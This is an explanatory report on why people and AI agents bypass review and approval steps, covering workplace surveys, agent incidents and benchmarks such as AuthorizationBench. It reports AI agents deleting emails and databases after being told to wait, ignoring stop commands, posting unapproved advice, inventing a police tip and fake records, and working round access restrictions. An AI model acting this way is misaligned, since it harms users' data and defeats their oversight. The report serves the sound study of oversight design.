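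The burden of a review explains why someone might skip it once. The sociologist Diane Vaughan's work on the Challenger disaster helps explain how skipping can become a habit that no longer feels like breaking a rule. The space shuttle exploded in January 1986 after an O-ring, a rubber seal in one of its booster rockets, failed. Engineers had known for years that the seals were getting damaged. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes how they made repeated fixes, the shuttle kept coming back safely, and NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk.

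Vaughan (1996), in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, called this process the *normalisation of deviance*. After ten years studying the documents, Vaughan attributed the decision to schedule pressure, knowledge scattered among separate groups, and a culture in which people explained away unwelcome test results. Vaughan rejected the usual account that managers under pressure to launch had knowingly overruled the engineers.

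A safe return was only weak evidence that the seals were good enough. A skipped review that causes no trouble is also only weak evidence that the review was unnecessary. If one AI draft in 50 contains a serious error, someone who skips review 20 times has about a two-in-three chance of never sending out a faulty draft. That person would naturally conclude that the review wasn't doing much. Many errors in office documents also go unnoticed, so even people who send out a bad figure may think their record is clean.

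Once a whole team has reached that conclusion, a new member learns the shortcut as the ordinary way of working. Koppel and colleagues suspected that some former workarounds in the hospitals they studied might have become "best practices" in this way, in which case the study would have missed them.

Challenger was a single case, and NASA's engineers discussed the seals at formal reviews before each flight, whereas an office that stops sending memos to a reviewer may never discuss having stopped. The comparison is useful mainly for its account of how people learn from near misses, and it doesn't show how often this happens with AI.

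### How common is hidden or forbidden AI use?

The broadest survey is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. Between November 2024 and January 2025, the researchers surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries, about 32,000 of whom had jobs. Among employees who used AI at work, 57% had hidden it, either by not mentioning it or by presenting AI-generated content as their own. Almost half had used AI in ways that broke their employer's policies.

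These figures include people who had done these things only rarely. About two in five had concealed their AI use at least sometimes. 66% had relied on AI output without evaluating it, but only 42% had done so more than rarely. More than half had used AI without knowing whether their employer allowed it, so they were not knowingly going round a gate.

Misuse, including uploading company information to public AI tools, was most common where employees said their organisation had banned generative AI (67%), compared with 56% where a policy guided its use and 33% where there was no policy. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that outright bans may be ineffective. They may be right, but this comparison can't establish it. Misuse was defined partly as breaking company policy, which employees without a policy are less able to do. Some employers may also have introduced a ban because staff were already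 misusing AI, and only about 6% of employees reported a ban.

More recent figures come mostly from companies that sell workplace technology. Lenovo surveyed 6,000 employees of large organisations in December 2025 and January 2026 and found that up to a third were using AI without oversight from their IT department, according to HRD's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*. TechRadar's *'Intentionally hide using AI'* reports a survey by the software company PagerDuty in which 66% of office workers had used AI tools for work that they thought their employer didn't permit. The surveys asked questions too different for their results to show a trend.

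An even higher figure comes from a 2025 study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Fortune (2025) reports that employees at over 90% of companies regularly used personal AI tools for work, while only 40% of companies had bought official subscriptions. The 90% figure is a share of companies, so a company counts however many of its employees use such tools.

Other surveys suggest that managers often know about this use. MarketingProfs describes an August 2025 poll of 1,003 American workers by the news site Cybernews, in which 59% used AI tools their employer hadn't approved. But 57% said their direct manager knew about such use and supported it. As with the multinational's security workarounds, the person who should enforce the rule may be helping people get round it.

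Atlassian, which makes software for office teams, found that nearly 80% of knowledge workers were entirely open with managers and colleagues about using AI, while the Melbourne finding was that 57% had concealed it. The samples and questions differed, so these results may not conflict. Someone who is usually open but once passed off a chatbot's paragraph as their own could honestly appear in both groups.

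Atlassian also found that people rated workers who mentioned using AI well below those who didn't, partly because mentioning it made them seem lazier. The penalty almost disappeared at companies that celebrated AI use. If a review gate applies only to AI-assisted work, submitting work to it means admitting to using AI. A worker who expects to lose respect for that has a motive to avoid the gate even if the review is instant.

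All these surveys rely on self-reports. They can show that unapproved use is widespread and that many workers don't know the rules, but their exact rates are unreliable because some people won't admit to misconduct even anonymously, and respondents will disagree about what "inappropriate" means.

These surveys also don't measure bypass. An analyst who drafts a memo with a forbidden chatbot and sends it to the senior colleague for review has broken a rule about tools, but the memo has still gone through the gate. If another analyst uses the company's approved chatbot and emails the result straight to a client, that is a bypass, and most of these surveys would miss it. To estimate coverage, an organisation has to trace its own outputs and check which ones somebody reviewed.

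### Evasion or bad design?

This evidence could mean that people evade controls when they can get away with it, which would call for monitoring and discipline. It could also mean that they go round gates that don't fit the work, in which case the better response would be to fix the gate.

The hospital and security research mostly supports the second reading. A nurse can't scan a barcode that is under a sticker, and an employee with no login can't follow the rules on logins. Changes to the barcode systems and hospital policies also reduced several of the workarounds that Koppel and colleagues had found. This is better evidence than people's own explanations, because people who break a rule have an interest in blaming it. Most of this research relies at least partly on interviews with them.

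The evidence on AI at work is less clear. In the Melbourne survey, employees who felt more strain at work also tended to use AI more carelessly (a modest correlation of 0.31), which is consistent with overload being a cause. But the highest earners and people with AI training were also more likely to use AI carelessly or inappropriately, even after the researchers controlled for how often people used it. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that such people may feel their seniority or expertise entitles them to decide for themselves. Redesigning the gate wouldn't do much to change that feeling.

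A badly fitting gate may still be worth having. Over a year at four of the hospitals, staff apparently changed what they were doing in response to 23,828 barcode warnings of a wrong medicine or patient. If those hospitals had dropped the scanners because nurses were working around them, they would have lost these corrections.

An organisation can look for signs of whether people bypass the gate to avoid delay or to evade scrutiny. If delay is the problem, bypasses should cluster on days when the queue is long and include plenty of work that would have passed easily. People would probably also have complained about the gate beforehand. If people are evading scrutiny, bypasses should cluster around work that a reviewer would probably reject, however long the queue is. Secrecy is a less reliable sign of evasion than it seems, because someone with good work may also hide it to avoid looking lazy.

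A better test is to make review quicker for a while and see how much work comes back to it. In the queue with 9.5 arrivals a day, a second reviewer working at the same speed would cut the average time to a decision from two days to about an hour, though the wait would rise a little as some of the work that had been going round the gate returned. If most of that work came back, delay was the main cause. If hardly any did, the organisation would have to consider other explanations, such as fear of rejection, embarrassment about using AI, or a team that had stopped thinking of review as something it needed to do.

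## What happens when an AI agent is told to wait for approval?

The nurses and office staff who bypassed checks usually had a reason, such as a slow queue or a label that wouldn't scan. An AI agent may act without approval simply because the instruction to wait is no longer in the text it is working from, or because the instruction never covered that action. In other cases the agent has a clear instruction to wait and acts anyway.

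### From a request to an action

A language model only produces text. To act, it needs a program, called a *harness*, that turns some of that text into commands. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) outlines a common arrangement.

The harness first gets a list of tools from each connected service, such as an email account. It gives the model each tool's name, description and inputs, along with the user's request. To use a tool, the model writes a *tool call*, a short structured message with the tool's name and inputs, such as a request to delete a particular email. Before anything happens to the email, the harness, or a separate program between the harness and the service, can check the call against a set of rules and then forward it, block it or prompt the user to approve it. If the call is forwarded, the service carries it out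 with the permissions of the account the agent uses. The harness then adds the result to the text the model sees, and the model writes its next message.

Approval can be required in three places. The user can write "ask me before deleting anything" in the request. The harness can hold every deletion until the user clicks "allow". Or the agent's account can lack permission to delete, so that someone whose account has that permission must do it.

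A written request to wait for approval is a policy-enforced gate. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a prohibition as a request that the agent weighs against others. Confirmation prompts and account permissions are architecture-enforced gates, but only for the actions someone has set them to cover.

A confirmation prompt also depends on software recognising which calls need one. A tool's name may not reveal what it does, and no central authority checks that developers have described their tools fully. Yan built a program in which a language model sorted tools into categories such as deleting, sending and spending, and compared its answers with labels three people had given to 120 tools. In a simulation where the user had banned a whole category, the program failed to block 14% of the tools in that category. Referring low-confidence cases to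 the user only cut this to 11%, because most of the program's mistakes were high-confidence classifications.

### An instruction that went missing

In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, had an AI agent called OpenClaw go through her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to", according to posts that Willison (2026) reproduced on a personal blog. The agent began deleting messages anyway.

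A screenshot shows Yue asking from her phone at 6.00 pm what the agent was doing, then telling it to stop three times in the next three minutes. The agent carried on. According to Wang and colleagues, she had to run to its computer to shut it down, and by then it had deleted more than 200 emails.

Yue blamed *compaction*. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. At each step, the harness sends the model the conversation so far, including the user's request and the results of earlier tool calls. When this gets too long, the harness replaces the older part with a summary. The user's request is among the oldest text, and with a large inbox it may be one sentence among thousands of emails. If the summary includes the request to tidy the inbox but omits the instruction to wait, the model continues without that instruction.

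Andrea, in *An AI safety researcher's agent deleted her inbox*, says the agent had spent weeks doing the same job on a smaller test inbox without trouble. Those weeks were very little evidence of how it would handle the real inbox. Suppose the context window holds 150,000 words and the average email has 300. A test inbox of 100 emails takes up 30,000 words, so compaction never happens, however often someone repeats the test. An inbox of 5,000 emails fills the window after about 500 emails.

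Nobody has confirmed Yue's explanation. *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* (Windows Central) reports that another user suggested the agent had standing instructions to be proactive. Yue replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find, but might have missed something.

The messages telling the agent to stop were new, so compaction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored them. The harness may not have passed them to the model until the model had finished what it was doing. A stop message only works if the model reads and follows it, but closing the program works either way. If the agent's account had been able to read email but not delete it, losing the instruction would have done no damage.

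### An answer posted without approval

The following month, a software engineer at Meta used an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The Information, a technology news site, reported that the agent then posted an answer there without the engineer's approval. Briefly's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* quotes The Verge as saying that only the engineer was supposed to see the answer.

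An employee followed the incorrect advice, which let engineers see sensitive company and user data they weren't authorised to see. They had access for nearly two hours according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, and over two hours according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

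Meta confirmed the incident but said that "no user data was mishandled". According to Futurism's *Panic Stations*, Meta's spokesperson stressed that the agent hadn't made any technical changes. The spokesperson also said the employee knew from a disclaimer in the footer that the answer came from a bot.

Meta has a point, since a person made the change that exposed the data. Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026) also reports that an employee told The Information that other security problems had made the incident worse. But the wrong advice reached that person because the agent had posted it. If the engineer had seen the answer first, they might have caught the mistake. The disclaimer was a weak substitute, because readers can't tell from an AI label on a colleague's forum reply whether the colleague has checked it.

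It isn't clear whether anyone had told the agent to wait for approval or the engineer had just assumed that it would. If the agent had been told, its post bypassed review, but otherwise there may have been no approval requirement to bypass. A read-only forum account would have prevented the problem either way.

### Actions that the instructions don't mention

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed several kinds of unintended behaviour by Claude models. In one, a model submitted a sensitive form on a real website. In another, models worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token.

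Anthropic had set a model to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was about an unsolved homicide. The model used a Philadelphia police form to send in an invented tip, claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the police system flagged the tip as spam and nobody investigated it. Police still criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the incident, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

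The model hadn't clearly broken its instructions. Anthropic had forbidden it to sign in to sites, open accounts, buy anything, give out personal data or send anything destructive. But the instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to the company's report, which Bot Mutiny quotes. A list of forbidden actions can't include everything most people would know not to do, such as inventing evidence in a murder case.

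A list of permitted actions is safer, because anything its author forgot needs approval. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended the same approach for computer systems in 1975. It leads to many more requests for approval, at least until the list covers ordinary work. Anthropic has taken the blunter measure of turning off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

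### How often do agents exceed their instructions?

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, tried to measure this with a test called AuthorizationBench. They collected 44 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user asked for and turned each one into a task. They then made 242 more tasks by varying the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent, for a total of 286.

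Each task specifies the user's request, what counts as completing it, and at least one action that the request doesn't authorise. In one task, which resembles the Meta incident, the user asks for help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum. In one run, the agent found the right fix but also posted sensitive code in a forum reply from the user's account.

The team ran every task with four models, each at low and high reasoning effort and in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. An AI judge decided whether the agent had taken a forbidden action, and a person who checked 100 of the runs agreed with the judge on 97.

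By design, the test environment did not block forbidden actions. If an agent tried to delete files it had no authority to delete, the deletion worked. Every task could also be completed without overstepping. The results therefore measure how well agents follow written instructions when nothing enforces them. An organisation that also restricts its agents' permissions should see fewer unauthorised actions.

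Agents took an unauthorised action in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for one set-up using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for one using GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It was almost the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) and high (19.1%). Agents also overstepped in 19.1% of the runs in which they completed the task, so a user who checked only whether the task was done would have missed most of the unauthorised actions.

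Whether the forbidden action would cause direct harm also made little difference. In 91 pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when the action would cause direct harm and 20.8% when it wouldn't, a gap that could be due to chance. In another 87 pairs, agents overstepped more often under the ordinary pressures of a job (23.5%) than when malicious instructions were planted in their surroundings (17.6%). Perhaps developers have put more work into making models resist attacks than into keeping them within the limits of a normal request.

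Zhang and colleagues overstate their result when they say that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one of them. They built the tasks from situations in which agents had already overstepped, and most everyday requests probably carry less risk of that. The figure could also be too low. The judge checked only for the forbidden actions listed for each task, so it could have missed other unauthorised actions. The runs lasted no more than five minutes, so the benchmark gives little evidence about long jobs like Yue's, in which an instruction can get lost.

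### What users and incident databases report

Two other research teams sorted real accounts of agents going wrong. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities and found 4,367 that described an agent handling a task in a way its user didn't expect. Those posts contained 6,623 complaints, because many had more than one.

| Complaint about the agent | Share of the 6,623 complaints |
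|---|---|
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Departed from the agreed plan | 11.5% |
| Did work outside the task | 7.5% |
| Took a consequential step without asking | 4.2% |
| Got round a security control | 1.3% |
| Asked for permission unnecessarily | 1.2% |

These are shares of complaints, so they don't measure how often agents fail. People chose what to post, most of the communities were for programmers or enthusiasts, and few people had reason to write about an agent that followed instructions. Mittal and colleagues also showed 73 experienced users descriptions of such failures and asked which ones they had encountered. Each person rated only five of the 23 types, but the resulting ranking barely correlated with the ranking on Reddit (0.03, where 1 would be a perfect match). For example, 5 of the 17 people asked about agents bypassing a security control said it had happened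 to them, though it made up barely 1% of the complaints.

Even these answers may be too low for the most serious failures, because users can't report what they haven't noticed. Participants generally expected the failures they rated most severe to be the hardest to notice, and these included an agent taking a consequential step without asking.

Changing the instructions was the most common change the same participants proposed for the future, at 36%. Failures in which an agent exceeded its authority led people to suggest tighter permissions. But across all the failures, people who had only imagined the problem were more likely to suggest this than people who had experienced it. Those who had experienced it tended to suggest better instructions and more checking by hand, so someone whose agent has ignored an instruction may respond by writing another one.

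The second taxonomy, by Wang and colleagues, covers 695 incidents from two public databases. In 242 of them, the agent was doing most of the work by itself. The agent went beyond what the user had delegated in 91 of these (38%). In 54 (22%), the user could see that something was wrong but had no real opportunity to stop it, and in 17 (7%), somebody tried to take back control and couldn't. An incident could fall into more than one group. In some incidents, agents damaged live systems. Others were minor, such as when a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs nearby and it bought a dozen for about $31.

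These databases contain publicly reported cases that caused harm or controversy, so an unauthorised action that nobody minded is unlikely to appear in them. Wang and colleagues say their counts describe the public record, not how often such failures happen. Calculating a failure rate would also require a count of all the tasks that agents completed without trouble, which no one has.

### Does it help if the agent asks?

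In AuthorizationBench, agents could send questions to a simulated user, and they did so before completing the task in 31.8% of runs. Claude Sonnet 5 asked in 45.6% of its runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 8.3%. Agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs where they asked and 21.6% of runs where they didn't.

This is a correlation, and because the agents chose when to ask, the runs with questions may have differed in other ways. For example, some tasks may have had an obvious boundary that both prompted a question and made the forbidden action easier to avoid. The pattern held after the researchers adjusted for the model, the harness, the reasoning effort and the type of work, but they didn't test the effect directly by making agents ask in a randomly chosen half of the runs. Even if asking caused the whole difference, making every agent ask would only have reduced the overall rate from 19.2% to 14.0%.

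The simulated user was also stricter than a real one, because it was scripted to refuse every unauthorised action an agent proposed. So in the 14.0% of runs where an agent asked and still overstepped, the agent had probably either asked about something else or gone ahead after a refusal. With a real user, the agent might also have gone ahead because the user approved the action.

Yan's main experiment, run in August 2026, tested how often people do this. The 113 participants, all US residents who didn't work in software, each supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Eleven of the assistant's 18 attempted actions were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven went beyond those tasks and included reading the user's bank transactions and buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

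One group of participants had to approve or refuse every action. For a second group, an AI reviewer allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

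| | Approved every action | Had an AI reviewer | Wrote own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions and rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Unnecessary actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Unnecessary actions approved when the participant was asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The group that relied on people's own rules blocked the fewest unnecessary actions. After statistical adjustment, its blocking rate was 20 percentage points lower than that of the group that approved everything. The gap with the AI-reviewer group was about 15 points, but it was no longer statistically reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

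Participants personally approved 133 of the 148 unnecessary actions that went ahead in this group, so the rules themselves were rarely the cause. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the assistant was about to act. In the second group, the AI reviewer referred all seven unnecessary actions to every participant, and people approved nearly half of them.

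It's harder to say why the group with rules approved so much. Participants who had chosen "never" for a category got no requests about it, so the requests went to more permissive people. That can't be the whole explanation, because 60% of all unnecessary actions went ahead in this group, counting those settled by a rule without a request, compared with 40% in the group that was asked about every action. Some participants may have felt they had already dealt with the risks when they wrote the rules. Yan also added people to this group after random assignment ended, so the groups may have differed from the start.

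Some approvals were reasonable. Nearly everyone agreed to a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which a sensible traveller might want. A user who reads such a request and approves it extends the agent's authority, which is one purpose of asking. Excluding the airport call, participants who were asked to approve every action still let through 32% of the unnecessary actions put to them, and those with their own rules let through 61%. But the money and private messages were imaginary, so participants may have been less careful than they would be with their own.

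### Approval fatigue

When an agent asks for approval too often, people can develop *approval fatigue* and start to click "allow" without reading what they are approving.

Yan's participants who approved every action took about eight seconds on each one. At that rate, an agent that made 200 requests a day would take up 26 minutes of its user's time, in 200 separate interruptions. A user who wanted to read a file or check a recipient before answering would need much longer. Users soon come to see approving everything at a glance, or switching the prompts off, as a reasonable way to get work done.

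Yan's results don't show fatigue, though. The group that saw the most requests also blocked the most unnecessary actions. But each person spent around 11 minutes on the study, and fatigue may take days or weeks of harmless requests to develop. Reddit users also complained more than three times as often about agents that failed to ask as about agents that asked too much. This is weak evidence against fatigue, since people who are used to clicking "allow" have little reason to complain about the requests.

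A better test would follow the same people for several weeks and compare how often they refused unnecessary actions at the beginning and at the end. If 95% of an agent's requests are reasonable, a careful user should approve about 95% of them, so a high overall approval rate alone can't distinguish a well-behaved agent from an inattentive user. Response times would help, as would people's answers to a few requests they ought to refuse.

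Developers have responded by making agents ask for approval less often. Yan notes that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, lets users set standing rules for particular commands and files, and has a mode in which a model reviews actions automatically. OpenAI's Codex combines approval settings and fixed rules with a sandbox, an area of the computer that limits what the agent can reach.

A sandbox makes some approval prompts unnecessary because the agent can't do much damage inside it. An automatic reviewer decides in the user's place, but Yan cites a test in which such reviewers missed some cases of agents exceeding their authority when the requests were deliberately ambiguous. Both methods leave the user with fewer requests to read, so the user may read them more carefully. But every action that an automatic reviewer wrongly allows takes effect without the user seeing it, so automatic review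 is worthwhile only if the added attention outweighs those misses.

Reducing the number of approval prompts doesn't fix the other weaknesses of an approval step. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent can skip the step, that the step may be missing for the one operation that matters, and that an agent can inherit the access of the person who was supposed to approve its actions.

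## How do AI-assisted changes reach live systems without review?

An AI agent that inherits an engineer's access can do the most damage in *production*, the live system that customers use. Software companies usually require review before a change reaches production, but AI-assisted changes have taken effect there without a second person's approval. The best-known disputes about this involve Amazon.

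### The normal route and the ways round it

Most teams keep their code in a shared repository that records every change. A programmer or an AI agent edits a copy and submits the edits as a *pull request* (also called a merge request). Automated tests run on the new code, a second person reads and approves it, and someone *merges* it into the main version. The team then *deploys* that version by installing and starting it in production. Some teams deploy automatically after every merge, so the approval is the last step that involves a person.

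Automated tests can't replace a human reviewer. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, cites research by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, which found that human reviewers would have rejected half of the AI-written solutions that had passed a prominent industry test.

A change can go live without a second person reviewing it. An engineer with direct access to production can alter it by typing a command, without a pull request. An administrator may be exempt from the repository's rules. During an outage, a team may install a fix before reviewing it. Much of what determines a system's behaviour may also be outside the repository, including customer records, access permissions and settings that someone edits on a web page. Those settings can include a chatbot's standing instructions, such as the prompt for xAI's Grok, which has been changed without approval.

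### Amazon's Cost Explorer outage

In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, a tool that Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers use to track their spending, stopped working in one region for 13 hours. The Financial Times reported the outage in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, according to GeekWire. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to the system, and Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The engineers had asked it to fix a minor bug, according to Neowin's *Internal AI bot caused AWS outages, Amazon says its employees' fault*.

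Amazon published a rebuttal blaming "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and pointed out that the outage had affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer enquiries. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro requests authorisation before taking any action unless the user configures it otherwise. In this case, the engineer was using a role (a set of permissions that a person or program takes on for a job) with "broader permissions than expected".

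These accounts are mostly compatible. The Financial Times story already included Amazon's "user error" explanation, and Amazon's rebuttal doesn't address whether Kiro deleted the environment. Amazon is right that someone using the same role could have deleted it by hand, but an engineer fixing a minor bug would be unlikely to do that. The outage apparently depended on both an overly broad role and an agent that chose a drastic fix.

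The public dispute over a second incident was sharper. Amazon employees told the Financial Times that AI tools had been involved in at least two recent disruptions, and Neowin reports that the second involved Amazon Q Developer, a chatbot for programmers. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event did happen, but in another part of Amazon.

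It isn't clear whether Kiro asked the engineer for permission in December. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent work without intervening. The Stack later reported that Kiro had "accidentally bypassed approval steps", but Amazon mentioned only the role in its explanation. The engineer might have switched off the prompts, or clicked "allow" without considering what the deletion would do.

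Even if the engineer had clicked carefully, that would have been the engineer's own approval, not a colleague's. After the outage, Amazon introduced "mandatory peer review for production access", which suggests that the engineer hadn't needed a colleague's review before. If so, there was no peer review to bypass, and adding it was sensible.

How much the new rule helps depends on what the peer reviews. The Stack notes that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access. If a colleague approves an engineer's access for the afternoon and the engineer then starts an agent, the colleague has reviewed none of the agent's commands. A role without permission to delete the environment would have prevented Kiro from deleting it, whatever anyone approved.

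Amazon had also been encouraging staff to use Kiro. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that leaders had set a goal of 80% weekly use and were tracking adoption closely. The goal would have increased the number of engineers giving Kiro their own permissions, though this doesn't show that anyone skipped a check to meet it.

### Other agents with access to production

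In July 2025, technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's AI coding agent when it deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the system. According to The Stack, the agent also generated fake user records. Lemkin recovered from the damage within a couple of hours, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the incident "unacceptable". The freeze was a policy-enforced gate. As with Summer Yue's inbox, only the agent's instructions prohibited the change, and it could still write to the database.

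PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, had a similar loss in April 2026. According to the AI Incident Database, a coding agent, reportedly running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a *staging environment*, a copy of the system for trying out changes. It used an access token, a code that lets a program into an outside service, to delete the production database and its backups. The token gave access to far more than the task required. An agent working unsupervised in staging can still damage live systems if it can reach credentials that work on them, though people often treat staging as safe.

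Railway, the company hosting the database, later recovered the data. It already had some protection against accidental deletion. Abdelwahab explains on Railway's blog that a user who deletes a project has to confirm it, and the deletion then waits 48 hours. But Railway had built its safeguards mostly into the screens and commands that people use, whereas agents tend to go through its API, the interface for other programs. The delay evidently didn't protect PocketOS from a deletion through the API. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway has since applied the delay more broadly. This gives the owner two days to notice that something is missing, though it isn't a review.

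Nolan describes how Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, lost a database while using Anthropic's Claude Code to update a website from a new laptop. Because of a small mistake in the laptop's set-up, the automation could not tell the real system from duplicates that were safe to delete, and it destroyed the real one, including years of course data. AWS support helped restore it. Grigorev wrote afterwards that letting the agent make and execute the changes from start to finish had removed safety checks that should have prevented the deletion.

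Each agent could act on production without first getting someone to merge its code, so stricter code review probably wouldn't have prevented any of these losses.

### The retail outages and the disputed sign-off rule

In March 2026, Amazon's shopping website had four severe incidents in a week. In the longest, customers couldn't check out, see prices or reach their account information for six hours, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). The company discussed the outages at a meeting on 10 March. A briefing note for the meeting mentioned a "trend of incidents" over recent months and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among their characteristics, according to the Financial Times's account in Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). The Financial Times saw two versions of the note and reported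 that someone had deleted the reference to AI before the meeting.

Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, by Amazon's account, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon nevertheless maintains that the cause was "unrelated to AI", because its systems had let one team's error spread further than it should have.

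Both explanations can be true. The engineer apparently made the error because the advice was wrong, and better limits would have contained it. The outage is also separate from the longer trend in the briefing note. The note and Amazon's statement could both be accurate, because the statement covers the recent incidents, while Roytburg reports that the pattern in the note went back to the third quarter of the previous year.

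At Amazon, much as with the wrong answer on Meta's internal forum, an engineer read the AI's advice, believed it and made the change. A required check on AI-written code wouldn't cover such a change, because the engineer made it. Even a careful reviewer might have had no reason to doubt the advice behind it, unless the engineer had mentioned where it came from. Amazon didn't say in its statement whether anyone reviewed the change.

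Amazon's response is also in dispute. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* cites an internal email obtained by the Financial Times and reports that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's approval for all AI-assisted changes. Amazon says it added no new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools. CNBC reported on internal documents in which Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible for the retail site's infrastructure, promised "controlled friction" for changes to its most critical parts. Treadwell may have proposed a rule that Amazon never adopted, or adopted in a narrower form, but the public evidence doesn't settle this.

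If Amazon did adopt the reported rule, the extra reading could lead senior engineers to approve changes without properly reviewing them. One Amazon engineer told Nolan that people were relying on AI so heavily that "they stop reviewing the code altogether". The rule would also depend on knowing which changes were AI-assisted, which is often hard to find out.

*Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) covers pull requests that change *infrastructure as code*, files that describe servers, networks and permissions so that teams can review changes to them like any other code. A mistake in these files can take down a whole system. Agents were involved in 38,621 of the pull requests, and in 27,842 of those (72%) their involvement wasn't disclosed. A review gate that relied on disclosure would have missed those 27,842 pull requests.

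Contributors may have a reason not to disclose AI use. The researchers compared pull requests within the same repository, adjusting for size, month and the tool involved. Projects were 4 percentage points less likely to merge an undisclosed agent pull request than a human one, and about 10 points less likely to merge a disclosed one. The disclosed changes may have been worse, or reviewers may have been harder on work labelled as AI. Atlassian similarly found that people thought less of colleagues who mentioned using AI. Requiring a second person to approve every change, whoever or whatever wrote it, avoids relying on contributors to disclose AI use.

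### How much agent-written code gets merged unreviewed?

Companies rarely publish figures on how much of their code human reviewers check, so researchers have studied public projects on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. Their results differ widely, mainly because the studies count different things as a review.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests from AIDev, a public dataset. All were in projects with at least 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. Of these pull requests, 61% had no recorded review and another 23% were reviewed only by AI agents. People took part in reviewing the remaining 16%.

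Those figures include pull requests that nobody merged. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) reports that projects merged 24,014 of the same 33,596, which leaves 9,582 unmerged. At least 11,039 of the merged pull requests (about 46%) therefore had no recorded review, since at most 9,582 of the 20,621 without one were unmerged.

Duma and colleagues compared agent-written and human-written pull requests in the same projects and found that people took part in reviewing them at nearly the same rate, 30.1% for agent-written and 30.8% for human-written. The content of the reviews differed more. About a quarter of the human comments on agent-written code were instructions to an AI agent, such as a request to fix a failed test, compared with under 2% on human-written code. A maintainer who makes such a request may have studied the code closely or may only have seen that the test failed.

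*On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger gap between AI-assisted and human work. The study also started from AIDev, but separated agents with their own accounts from people who submitted work they had done with an agent. In the second group, 79.0% of the 19,263 merged pull requests had no comment or review from any person other than the submitter, compared with 19.8% of human-only pull requests in the same projects.

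When an agent submitted the work from its own account, the figure was under 2%. This probably reflects the counting method as well as how people behaved. A comment from the person who gave the agent the task counts as outside feedback if the agent's account submits the change, but not if that person submits it under their own name.

Gao and colleagues also found that newcomers' AI-assisted changes got the least scrutiny. Of the AI-assisted changes from people with no earlier code in the project, 87% went in without outside feedback, compared with 61% of those from the top half of contributors by share of existing code. Newcomers' human-only changes, by contrast, got more comments than other people's. The researchers suggest that the AI-assisted changes may have been easy ones. Some apparent newcomers may also have been established contributors using another account, since the team didn't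 link accounts belonging to the same person.

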